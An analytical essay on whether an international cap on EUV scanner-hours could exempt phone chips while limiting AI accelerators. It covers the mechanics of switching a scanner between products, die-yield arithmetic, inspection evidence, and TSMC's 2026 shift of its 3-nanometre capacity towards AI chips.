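# Switching EUV scanners between consumer and AI chips, and whether a cap could exempt consumer chips

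## Why one machine prints both phone chips and AI chips

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that do this, called scanners. EUV scanners print both the main processors of new smartphones and AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models.

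EUV scanners are few and come from a single supplier, which makes them an obvious place to apply a limit on AI. But a cap on the scanners would also affect phones and personal computers, so governments would come under pressure to exempt consumer chips. Could they do that without exempting AI chips too? Factories do switch between the two kinds of chip, so there is direct evidence about switching. No cap on EUV scanners is in force, however, so how well an exemption would hold up can only be judged by analogy, mainly from export controls and from inspections in other industries.

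### How a scanner builds up a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across in the leading factories. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction on ASML's website that uses the iPhone 15 as its example, lists the steps as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. Deposition lays a thin film over the wafer. The factory then coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive layer, and the scanner projects a pattern onto it. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and etching removes the film under the gaps. At some stages there is also an ionization step, in which a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The factory repeats this cycle several dozen times for an advanced chip, forming the transistors first and then the wiring above them. EUV scanners print only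 the finest layers, and older machines using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the rest. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, and packaging gives each one a casing and electrical connections.

The circuit pattern comes from a mask, also called a reticle. Nikon's *Fabricating high-precision, multifunctional semiconductors* describes a glass plate that carries the pattern and lenses that shrink it onto the wafer, which is how DUV machines work. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV scanner uses mirrors in a vacuum, and its mask is also a mirror. Each pattern needs its own mask, as Electronics360's *Fundamentals of lithography* (2022) explains, so each chip design needs a set of masks that can't be used for any other design. Each tool in the factory also stores recipes, which are the settings for a given product at a given step, such as the amount of light, the focus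 or the etching time. Switching a scanner to another product therefore means changing the mask and the recipe.

An EUV scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. This rectangle, called the exposure field, measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres and holds as many copies of the chip design as will fit. A typical phone chip, measuring 13 by 8.25 millimetres, fits eight times. Nvidia's H100 AI accelerator, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills the field alone. The usual geometric estimate gives almost 600 of these phone chips per wafer, or a little over 60 H100s, before losses to defects.

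In one hour of working time, called a scanner-hour, a scanner exposes roughly as many wafers with a phone chip's mask as with an AI accelerator's. Factories usually measure their capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers entering production. It isn't possible to tell from either scanner-hours or wafer starts which kind of chip a factory is making.

The newest EUV scanners, High-NA machines, are a partial exception. They print finer detail but only half the field at a time. TechInsights' *UV's Geopolitical Horizons* treats the resulting limit on large dies as the only open question about demand for these machines, and reports that Intel already has them in volume manufacturing. A phone chip fits easily in half a field, but a die the size of the H100 is too large. A designer can still split a large accelerator into smaller dies and join them, so a chip printed on a High-NA scanner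 is not necessarily a consumer chip.

### What separates a phone chip from an accelerator

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, with its own materials, steps and design rules. Node names such as 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature on the chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, uses its nodes to make chips for firms that design them but own no factories. It has used its 5-nanometre family (N5) to make both the A16 Bionic, one of the iPhone processors in Li's introduction, and the H100.

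Two chips made on the same node use the same scanners and share almost all their process steps, including most of the films, etches and tools. They differ mainly in the pattern printed on the wafer and the size of the die. Some process steps also differ, because TSMC offers variants of a node for higher speed or lower power, and some designs need more layers of wiring than others.

A bigger difference comes after the wafer is finished. An accelerator has to move so much data between processor and memory that ordinary memory chips on a circuit board are too slow. Nearly all leading data-centre accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies with vertical connections running through it, placed right beside the processor. Joining the processor dies and the HBM into one unit takes advanced packaging. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS, the dies sit side by side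 on a layer that carries very dense wiring between them. A phone chip has no HBM and goes into a smaller, cheaper package, generally with low-power memory on top.

AI chips also depend on EUV scanners for their memory, HBM. Memory makers use EUV for their most advanced products, and the same factories supply both HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. An agreement that covered only processors would let memory firms decide how to split production between the two.

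### Who makes and owns the scanners

ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems, as Tech Policy Press noted in July 2026. Few companies buy them. Heise's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron among the firms whose long-term plans drive ASML's orders. Those orders brought ASML record revenue of 32.7 billion euros in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel bought the first High-NA machine designed for mass production and that SK Hynix has another in one of its factories.

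The United States has blocked the export of EUV machines to China since 2019, according to an Economist article in The Nightly. The article also reports the Trump administration's allegation that China has obtained the technology anyway, which ASML denies. Chinese chipmakers buy many of ASML's older machines. In the year that Tom's Hardware describes, they bought 33% of ASML's tools by number, for factories on older nodes.

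So a cap would involve only one manufacturer and a handful of owners. That makes the machines much easier to count than the chips, which leave the factory by the million, but a count doesn't show how the owners use the machines.

### Limits on the machines are already in dispute

Existing controls on chipmaking machines restrict who may buy them. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that controlling the machines matters more than controlling any specific chip, and objects that ASML still sells and services equipment for Chinese firms. In November 2026 the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would tighten the export rules, citing sovereignty and economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af*, 2026). A week later, with a vote in Congress approaching,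 The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026) described one of the government's strongest warnings yet to Washington.

That quarrel is about China, but a 2026 article in the Dutch daily De Volkskrant made a broader proposal. Kritika Maheshwari, a philosopher, and Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, wanted ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, the American chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. According to IO+'s *Elon Musk's Terafab puts the chip sector under pressure* (2026), the factory could cost 119 billion dollars, up from early assumptions of about 25 billion, and Intel has joined as production partner. Quartz (2026) reported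 in June that Musk had pitched the project to ASML's employees and expected ASML to be a key supplier.

In July, van Gerven (2026), an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, replied in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*. He wrote that the concerns are justified because AI is advancing faster than governments can set up meaningful democratic oversight. But he objected to an export ban as the solution, and argued that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

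The two positions are closer than they look. An international agreement still has to limit something that the parties can measure, and scanners are one candidate. Any test of the buyer, including the one Maheshwari and Barten propose, also has a practical weakness, because the firm that buys the scanner is usually not the firm that designs the chip. TSMC could pass their test and go on printing accelerators for customers who would fail it. A sales rule also doesn't cover scanners that chipmakers already own. A cap on scanner-hours would limit the use of those machines whoever owned them, which is why it would limit phone chips too.

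The objection that chip restrictions could hurt consumers predates the AI debate. When governments were discussing limits on DUV machines for China, Fortune (2023) warned that the effects could spread to general-purpose chips, including those in consumer electronics, unless the restrictions were highly targeted. Apple, PC makers and governments whose voters buy phones would raise the same objection to a cap on EUV scanners. Negotiators would want a response ready, and the natural one is a carve-out, an exemption for one class of products.

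### Three forms of carve-out

A carve-out by product exempts a type of chip regardless of which factory makes it, so accelerators would count against the cap but phone processors would not. Its effect depends on how the rule defines the exempt type. Phone chips and data-centre accelerators are easy to tell apart, but many chips fall between them. Nvidia's largest gaming processors, for example, are consumer products with very big dies and no HBM, and they run AI models well.

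A cap could exempt consumer chips by factory or production line. The agreement would list certain lines as consumer lines and leave their scanners out of the count. The parties would not have to argue about each chip, and inspectors would know where to go. But an exempt scanner is physically the same as a capped one and can use a mask for an AI accelerator as readily as one for a phone chip, so the exemption would be only as reliable as the checks on what enters and leaves the line.

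A carve-out by customer exempts orders from named firms, such as phone makers. It suits contract chipmakers, which already keep records by customer, and it is the cheapest to run. It is probably also the weakest, because a phone company can design chips for servers, and a firm that orders chips can pass them to someone else.

### The case against any exemption, and the reply

Goods are fungible when one unit will do as well as another. Scanner-hours on the same node are nearly fungible, even allowing for the time a factory loses in switching between chips. If they are fungible, a factory could use the hours exempted for consumer chips to make AI chips instead, so the real limit on AI chips is the capped hours plus all the exempt ones.

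Suppose, for illustration, that the factories covered by an agreement run 400,000 scanner-hours a year, 300,000 on consumer chips and 100,000 on accelerators. The agreement caps accelerators at 100,000 hours and exempts consumer chips. If the factories divert 5% of the exempt hours to accelerators, they add 15,000 hours and exceed the cap by 15%. In general, the percentage overshoot is the diverted share of exempt hours multiplied by the ratio of exempt to capped hours, which is three to one here. When the exempt sector is large, a diversion small enough to pass for noise in the consumer figures can seriously breach the AI limit.

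An exemption can also fail without anyone cheating. If negotiators set the cap at the existing total of 400,000 hours and then stop counting consumer chips, accelerator production could lawfully grow to four times its present level once there are enough scanners. To prevent this, negotiators would have to subtract the exempted consumer hours from the cap. Because the exempt sector has no ceiling, firms could also keep adding scanners to it. Even if those scanners printed only phone chips for years, a government could switch them to accelerators soon after leaving the agreement.

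The reply is that scanner hours may be interchangeable, but the finished products are still recognisable. An accelerator wafer holds some 60 large dies, whereas a phone wafer holds hundreds of small ones. The accelerator dies then go to an advanced packaging plant, where they are packaged with HBM. An inspector needs to know only what a scanner actually printed, and several separate stages leave evidence of that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of chip factories among ten ways to check compliance. These inspections would establish how many chips a factory makes and confirm that the chips conform to the agreement's hardware rules.

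The reply is weaker if designers can easily change the features that identify an accelerator. Those features are engineering choices, and a cap would give designers a reason to choose differently. They can split a large die into several small ones. Nearly all leading accelerators use HBM, but some designs do without it. The American firm Groq, for example, designed accelerators that keep their working data in memory on the processor die. Such changes reduce performance or cost money, but a definition based on a single feature would still encourage designers to make them.

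Timing is the other difficulty, because packaging gives the clearest evidence but comes last, after the factory has spent the scanner-hours and made the dies. Finished wafers can also sit in storage or cross a border before anyone packages them. Inspectors could identify an accelerator much earlier from its masks, since no scanner can print it without its own set. But masks are among a chip designer's most closely guarded possessions, so designers would have reason to object to an inspector who could read them. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may also see on-site inspections as intrusive.

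## Switching one scanner from a phone chip to an AI chip, step by step

An EUV scanner changes masks many times a day even in a factory that makes only phone chips, because every layer of a chip needs its own mask and one scanner may print several layers. Switching to an AI accelerator's mask is the same mechanical operation and takes minutes. Preparing to make the accelerator can take far longer. A factory that already makes both chips has almost nothing to prepare. If the accelerator's design exists but the factory has never made it, preparation takes months, or more than a year if the design is for another company's process. If nobody has designed the accelerator yet, it takes years. Claims about how fast factories can switch often assume different cases.

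### Changing the mask and the recipe

Suppose a factory already makes phone chips and AI chips on the same node. One of its scanners has just finished a lot of phone chips. A lot is a batch of up to 25 wafers that move through the factory together. The next lot in the queue is for AI chips.

The scanner now needs the accelerator's mask for that layer, and another scanner may be using it. *Parallel Machine Scheduling with a Single Resource per Job* (2018) studies mathematically how to order jobs in a lithography area when each job needs one particular mask as well as a free machine. A planner can usually avoid the wait by ordering the jobs well or by keeping a second copy of a heavily used mask.

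An EUV scanner works in a vacuum, so a mask from outside is delayed while it passes through an airlock. *Lithography tool having a vacuum reticle library coupled to a vacuum chamber* (del Puerto and Eurlings), an ASML patent from the early 2000s, describes a way to avoid that delay by storing several masks inside the vacuum. When the operator requests one, a robot takes it to a station for rough alignment, then lifts the old mask off the stage with one gripper and sets down the new one with another. A later ASML patent, *Rapid exchange device for lithography reticles* (Lansbergen, Harrold and colleagues, 2018), describes a rotating carrier with two or three arms, which can load one mask while it aligns the next. Neither patent gives a time in seconds or proves that ASML builds its scanners this way, but both designs are plainly meant for frequent mask changes.

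*Models of Clustered Photolithography Tools for Fab-Level Simulation* (Park, Park and Morrison, 2017) gives the best published times, from a detailed simulation based on industry data. In the simulation, aligning the mask takes 210 to 260 seconds per lot. A factory may do this for every lot to ensure quality, even when the product hasn't changed. In that case, much of the delay isn't caused by switching.

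The scanner also works with a track, a row of attached machines that coat each wafer with resist, bake it and develop it. If the next lot needs different coatings, the track must first empty and then takes 240 to 420 seconds to set up. Together the two delays come to between 7.5 and 11 minutes, plus the time for emptying. But two chips on the same node will often use the same coatings for the same layer, and then the track doesn't need to be emptied or set up again.

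These times aren't specific to EUV, and a current EUV scanner probably needs less time. At its rated speed, it exposes 25 wafers in under seven minutes, so a four-minute pause before every lot would cut its output by more than a third. Factories can also run several lots with the same mask in a row, which spreads the delay over more wafers.

Loading the recipe adds very little time to the switch, because sending a file of settings takes seconds at most. Ausschnitt, Barker and colleagues described an automated system in which a central computer sends the exposure tool its settings for each product and layer. The system predicts three settings for every lot in the queue: the dose (the amount of light), the focus, and the overlay (how accurately a layer lines up with the one beneath it).

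### Test wafers and lapsed qualifications

Before exposing a whole lot, the factory may print and measure a single wafer, which Ausschnitt and colleagues call a send-ahead wafer. Their system could use its measurements to set the dose, focus and overlay, but it could also use measurements from earlier lots, so a factory that made the same accelerator last week may not need a send-ahead wafer. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* describes a similar function on Nikon's DUV machines. The machine derives the best alignment from a pilot wafer, saves it in the recipe, and applies it whenever someone selects that recipe. If the factory does need a send-ahead wafer, it has to coat, expose, develop and measure it, and an hour or two is a reasonable estimate for that.

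Alignment checks then continue during production and don't require a separate stop. According to ASML's product page for its current standard model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the scanner takes measurements inside the machine and corrects its optics and stages for each wafer.

The switch takes longer if the scanner hasn't done this kind of work recently. Engineers must qualify a machine for a product family by showing that it prints within the permitted tolerances, and this qualification can lapse. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) models a lithography area where a machine stays qualified for a family only if it runs another job from that family within a set interval. Otherwise, it needs a new qualification run, which is usually time-consuming and may have to be done or approved by hand by process engineers. The paper doesn't give a duration,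 but a few hours to a few days seems likely, depending on how many layers the engineers have to check.

Qualification rules could help inspectors enforce a carve-out by production line. A scanner that prints only phone chips for months may lose its qualification for accelerators, and the factory would have to run some accelerator wafers on it to get it back. An inspector could find those wafers. However, this depends on how the factory defines a family. If it groups jobs by layer and process instead of by product, ordinary phone wafers could also keep the scanner qualified for accelerators.

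### A design that is new to the factory

If the factory has never made the accelerator, it first needs masks for it. Chipmakers seldom publish times for this stage or the ones that follow, so the figures here are rules of thumb. Writing one EUV mask with an electron beam takes roughly half a day, and the mask shop then has to etch, inspect and often repair it. An advanced chip needs about 80 masks, including those for DUV machines, and a complete set takes several weeks to two months to make. The factory can start the first wafers before the last masks arrive.

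Those wafers then go through the entire process, and the designer tests the resulting chips. If the design has an error, the designer needs new versions of some masks and has to wait for more wafers. Reliability tests add more time. A standard endurance test runs sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Going from a completed design to volume production usually takes around a year. A firm willing to accept more risk can order production wafers before the tests finish.

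A design already in production elsewhere needs less work, but how much less depends on where it is being made. Moving it to another of the same company's factories, on the same node, mostly means copying or shipping the masks and qualifying the product on the new tools, which probably takes a few months. Companies also split the work on a single chip between sites. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC is moving certain process layers to other factories to free capacity on its 3-nanometre family, N3. An inspector who watched one building would then see only some of the layers of each chip.

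Moving a chip design between companies is much harder. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have different design rules, transistors and libraries of standard circuit blocks, so designers have to redo much of the physical layout. That takes a year or more, and the new layout then needs new masks. A customer can avoid the delay by preparing for two manufacturers from the start, as Tesla is doing with its AI5 and AI6 chips at Samsung and TSMC, according to Chiam and colleagues.

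If the accelerator hasn't been designed yet, a new high-end chip typically takes two to three years from first plans to volume production. A factory that makes only phone chips and has no accelerator customer is therefore far from making accelerators, even though its scanners could already print them. TSMC, by contrast, has masks for both kinds of chip and makes both on N3.

### From the first exposure to a finished chip

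Even in the fastest case, the scanner has printed only one layer of one lot on the day it switches, and the wafers still need hundreds of other steps before they yield finished accelerators. Factories commonly allow one to one and a half days per patterned layer, or 80 to 120 days for 80 layers. Testing, cutting and advanced packaging then add several weeks.

Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator, which uses an N3 process, provides a rough check on this. Chiam and colleagues report that its wafers began entering production in early 2026, ahead of a large increase in output in the second half of the year. That is consistent with a lag of around half a year between starting the wafers and having chips in quantity, although a production ramp also includes time for solving problems.

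Once a wafer carries a phone chip's transistors, it can only become phone chips or scrap. If the factory decides on Monday to start nothing but accelerators, its scanners will still spend most of that week on phone wafers that started earlier. The accelerators' share of scanner time grows over weeks as the phone wafers move on. If the switch were very urgent, the factory could store the phone wafers, at a cost, or throw them away.

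EUV work also comes early in wafer processing, because the transistors and the first levels of wiring have the finest patterns. The factory therefore uses up an accelerator's scanner-hours well before it has a working chip. This helps with enforcing a cap, because inspectors who detect the switch at the scanner have perhaps two or three months before the first AI chips come out. However, chips delivered in one accounting period may have used scanner-hours from the period before.

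### What one scanner-hour produces

The NXE:3800E exposes more than 220 wafers per hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. Each exposure is one pass of one wafer under the scanner, and a finished wafer needs many passes. Trade analysts usually put N3E, the more widely used early version of N3, at about 19 EUV layers, though TSMC doesn't publish the number. If we round this to 20 passes per wafer, one scanner-hour provides the EUV work for 220 / 20 = 11 finished wafers.

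The usual estimate of how many dies of area A fit on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The phone chip has an area of 107 square millimetres, and an accelerator die the size of the H100's has an area of 814.

Defects then ruin some of the dies. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area A with no defects is e^(−AD). A density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre is plausible for a mature process, and the table uses it for both chips.

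| | Phone chip | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per exposure field | 8 | 1 |
| Dies per wafer | 594 | 63 |
| Share without a defect | 90% | 44% |
| Good dies per wafer | 534 | 28 |
| Dies per scanner-hour, before defects | about 6,500 | about 690 |
| Good dies per scanner-hour | about 5,900 | about 310 |

By this estimate, a factory gives up about 19 good phone chips for each good accelerator die. Before defects, the ratio is a little over nine. Defects raise it because a speck of dust that would ruin one of the eight phone chips in a field ruins the whole accelerator. In practice the penalty is smaller, since designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off. The H100's full design, for example, has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the main version.

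The switch itself loses very little production by comparison. In ten minutes, a scanner makes about 37 passes, which is the EUV work for fewer than two finished wafers. Losing that much would hardly discourage a factory from diverting an exempt scanner, even for a single shift.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses two large dies, so 28 good dies would make 14 GPUs. Chiam and colleagues' estimate of TSMC's potential output from reallocated phone wafers works out to only about six Rubin GPUs per wafer. Lower yields on a new chip may explain part of the gap, and so may the N3 processors and networking chips that Rubin servers also need. The figures in the table are best read as the upper end for products like Rubin.

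### Why the real figures vary

The number of passes depends on the node variant. Chiam and colleagues say that N3E has far fewer EUV layers than the first version, N3B, which was more expensive for that reason. Analysts usually estimate about 25 layers for N3B. On that estimate, a scanner-hour supports 8.8 finished N3B wafers and 11.6 N3E wafers. A factory that moved its scanners from N3B phone chips to N3E accelerators would get almost a third more wafers from the same hours. It would also need the other tools for N3E and couldn't reuse its N3B masks.

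A layer that needs a higher dose also takes longer, because a scanner delivers more light by moving the wafer more slowly. Engineers may choose a higher dose to reduce random printing errors, which are especially harmful on large dies. Better resists can lower the dose needed. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* reports that imec, a Belgian research centre, made some EUV resists respond 15 to 20% faster by baking them in air with more oxygen. A factory that adopted this could print more wafers per hour without changing the scanner.

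Real output is often well below the specification. ASML (2023) reported a demonstration of 185 wafers per hour on the previous model, the NXE:3600D. SemiWiki's *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* estimates that the machines in use from 2019 to 2022 often averaged fewer than 40 wafers an hour while running, unless they stood idle for long periods. Very high doses would explain such a low rate. At 40 an hour, a scanner-hour supports two finished wafers instead of 11. Current scanners are faster, but an agreement that used ASML's rated speed to convert scanner-hours into chips could be wrong by a large factor.

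The conversion from scanner-hours to wafers will also change over time. Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* quotes an ASML executive who expects customers to reach about 330 wafers per hour by the end of the decade. At that rate, a cap fixed in scanner-hours would allow 50% more wafers than it would today.

The High-NA machines need a separate conversion. They processed 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). They were available only 84% of the time in July 2026, and ASML was aiming for 90% by the fourth quarter. Counting wafer passes instead of hours would remove most of these problems, since a pass is much the same on a fast scanner as on a slow one. The parties would still need to know how many passes each product takes.

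### What the scanner's log can show

An inspector couldn't identify the product from a log of when each wafer entered and left the scanner, because eight phone chips fill the exposure field exactly, one H100-sized die fills 95% of it, and the scanner moves over both at nearly the same speed.

The number of fields printed per wafer might still give a small clue to which chip is being made. ASML tested an older model, the NXE:3400B, with 96 full-size fields per wafer, which together cover more than the wafer's area, so some must extend past the edge. These partial fields can still contain complete chips on a phone wafer, but they contain none on an accelerator wafer, and a factory that skipped them would print only about 63 fields. But factories often print partial fields anyway to keep later steps such as etching and polishing even across the wafer, and a factory trying to hide AI chip production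 would certainly print them.

Academic researchers have run into the same limit. An industry partner gave Park and colleagues a log of wafers moving from one process to the next, without recipes or processing times. The log was good enough to test a model of the tool's speed, but no one could have learned from it what the factory was making.

Mask and recipe records come much closer to showing which chip the scanner is printing. In Del Puerto and Eurlings' patent, the scanner identifies each mask with a camera or bar-code reader and stores data about it so that the robot can fetch the right one. If a log links every lot to a mask's identity, an inspector can see when the scanner switches designs. The recipe's name would help in the same way. But the factory chooses both the mask codes and the recipe names, and it could give an AI chip's mask a phone chip's code. The inspector needs some way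 to tie these labels to the actual pattern, such as checking masks and finished chips.

The scanner's measurements of the wafer might offer a tie of this kind. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes measurements of each wafer inside the machine, and scanners map the height of the surface to keep it in focus. Layers already on the wafer leave slight differences in height. If the pattern of these differences repeats eight times within a field, the field probably holds eight dies. Nobody appears to have tested this as an inspection method, and a large accelerator with many identical processing blocks could make the map harder to read.

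The factory's tracking system holds the most complete record. It follows each lot through every tool and links it to a product, a customer, a recipe and a set of masks. The final electrical test adds independent evidence, since the tester touches each die separately and records the results on a wafer map. A map with 63 positions can't come from a wafer of 594 phone chips. A factory could easily falsify one of these records, but it would have to make the tracking system, the test maps, the mask shop's orders and the packaging company's receipts all agree.

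Counting mask sets wouldn't reveal how many accelerators a factory makes. At the rated speed, one mask can print its layer on 220 wafers an hour. A set of 20 EUV masks, each used around the clock in a different scanner, could therefore serve more than 150,000 wafers a month. The real number is lower because masks need cleaning and scanners need maintenance, but one set is still enough for a very large diversion. An inspector should therefore treat the first accelerator mask on an exempt line as a breach, rather than wait for more to appear.

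The inspector could instead compare the passes with the phone chips that leave the factory, which would catch a large diversion but miss a small one. If an exempt line starts 1,000 wafers and secretly uses 50 of them for accelerators, it gains about 1,400 good accelerator dies and loses about 27,000 phone chips, or 5% of its output. The factory can explain the shortfall by reporting that 85% of its phone chips were good instead of 90%. That corresponds to a defect density of about 0.15 per square centimetre instead of 0.10, which is believable for a new process or a bad quarter. To catch a diversion of this size, the inspector would also need to see the test maps and count the dies on each wafer.

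## How TSMC moved advanced capacity towards AI chips in 2026

The largest known switch from consumer chips to AI chips is happening on TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3's output that year and 86% in 2027. Phones and PCs had previously made up most of the demand. If the estimates hold, scanners that printed mainly consumer chips in 2025 will print mostly AI chips in 2027.

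TSMC is shifting capacity towards AI chips openly, for profit and with no cap in force, so this is good evidence of how much capacity can move but weaker evidence of how a factory would behave if it were trying to hide such a shift.

Chiam and colleagues' 60% includes accelerators, the central processors (CPUs) that run AI servers, and the networking chips that connect them. Most of the remaining 40% goes to phone chips and other CPUs, such as those in PCs. Negotiators who wanted to cap only accelerators would have to decide how to classify server CPUs, a growing category. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centres.

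Phones and PCs would almost certainly get fewer N3 wafers, as well as a smaller share of them. For their share to drop from 40% to 14% without their getting fewer wafers, N3's total output would have to nearly triple (40/14) in one year. A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, as Wei explained in April on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He announced three more N3 factories on that call, but the earliest would start volume production in the first half of 2027.

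The switch also took years to prepare. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta had all designed accelerators for N3, and Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead. So the slow steps, designing the chips and making their first masks, were complete or well advanced before capacity began to shift from phone chips to AI chips.

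### Why phones looked likely to give way

AI firms wanted more N3 wafers than TSMC could make, and TSMC had no spare cleanroom space for more tools. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run at over 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. In the short run, a customer could get many more wafers only if another customer took fewer.

Phones were the next largest use of N3 after AI, but phone sales had almost stopped growing. AI firms were willing to pay whatever it took to get more computing power, and they had several years of commitments from the big AI labs. Each AI chip also brings TSMC more revenue than a phone chip, because its die is larger and its packaging is more complex.

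AI demand had also driven up memory prices, which made phones more expensive to build. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to raise their prices and buyers to hold back. In March, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were still ordering chips on the assumption that phone sales would grow by a few per cent in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs that forecasters would instead predict a fall of a little over 10%.

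TSMC can make fewer phone wafers on N3 because a phone maker cancels orders or moves its next chip to another node, or because TSMC gives the capacity to another customer. The total looks the same in each case, but each would raise different problems for an exemption.

There is little public evidence of large cancellations. On TSMC's January call, Wei said phone customers hadn't changed their behaviour. He said TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. By April he acknowledged a slightly softer market for phones and PCs, but said high-end phones were still doing better. In July he said rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and he repeated this in October, according to the Chinese transcript of the third-quarter call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Wei has an interest in sounding confident to investors, but large cancellations by Apple or Qualcomm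 would be hard to hide for three quarters.

There is better evidence for a move to TSMC's 2-nanometre family, N2. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, July 2026) reported that phone-chip makers were moving their flagship products there, partly for better specifications but mainly to avoid the heavily booked 3-nanometre process (N3) and secure more supply. Chiam and colleagues had expected something similar. They attributed part of AI's rise to 86% to phone makers' existing plans to move to N2, and thought the N3 shortage was bringing those plans forward. Liu also reported that cloud AI was tightening N2 supply, so the move may not have helped phone makers for long.

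How TSMC chooses between customers is the most disputed part. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker" and write that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics. Wei denied this in April, saying that TSMC does not "play favorites". The two accounts may be compatible, because any rule for sharing scarce wafers favours some customers. If TSMC gave priority to customers that made large commitments years ahead, AI firms would benefit even if the rule applied equally to everyone.

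Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU*, reported in September that TSMC was adjusting its allocation as orders changed, and that Amazon's chip unit was getting more N3 capacity. Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Since Apple, TSMC's largest phone customer, kept its position, any reduction in capacity for phone chips probably affected smaller customers more. Some of those customers also work on AI chips. MediaTek, known mainly for phone chips, helps Google design some of its TPUs, so exempting MediaTek's orders from a cap could also exempt AI accelerators.

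Under a cap, TSMC would clearly be in breach if it gave exempt phone capacity to an AI customer. Cancellations and moves to N2 are harder cases, because they leave exempt scanner-hours idle through no fault of TSMC's. The agreement would need to specify in advance whether those hours expire. If they don't, a weak year for phones would let TSMC lawfully make more AI chips.

### What TSMC's revenue figures can confirm

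TSMC publishes its revenue by type of product and by node, but not how much of each node's revenue comes from each type of product, so nobody outside the company can check the 60% estimate directly. The table combines figures from TSMC's calls with the third-quarter figures in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). The dollar figures for phones and high-performance computing (HPC) are each category's share multiplied by total revenue.

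| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, billion dollars | 33.7 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| HPC, share of revenue | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| HPC, billion dollars | 18.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.8 |
| Phones, share of revenue | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Phones, billion dollars | 10.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| N2, share of wafer revenue | not given | not given | 3% | 8% |
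| N3, share of wafer revenue | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5, share of wafer revenue | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |

The phone share of revenue fell by a third in three quarters, but phone revenue in dollars fell by only about 9%. Part of that drop is seasonal, because phone makers buy most heavily in the second half of the year. Phone revenue hardly changed between the third quarter of 2025, when it was 9.9 billion dollars (about 30% of 33.1 billion), and a year later, when it was 9.8 billion. HPC revenue grew by about two thirds over the same period.

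The number of wafers sold can fall even when revenue is flat. N2 wafers cost considerably more than N3 wafers, so phone makers who moved to N2 would have paid more for the same number of wafers. If the average price of a phone wafer rose by 10%, flat revenue would mean about 9% fewer wafers.

HPC revenue is also a poor measure of AI revenue. In 2025, HPC made up 58% of TSMC's revenue, but AI accelerators made up only a high-teens percentage, or roughly a third of the category. The rest includes server CPUs, networking chips and consumer PC processors. HPC also includes most of TSMC's advanced packaging, which the company expected to make up a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue. If packaging were 12% of revenue and all of it counted as HPC, excluding it would lower HPC's share of second-quarter revenue from 66% to 61%.

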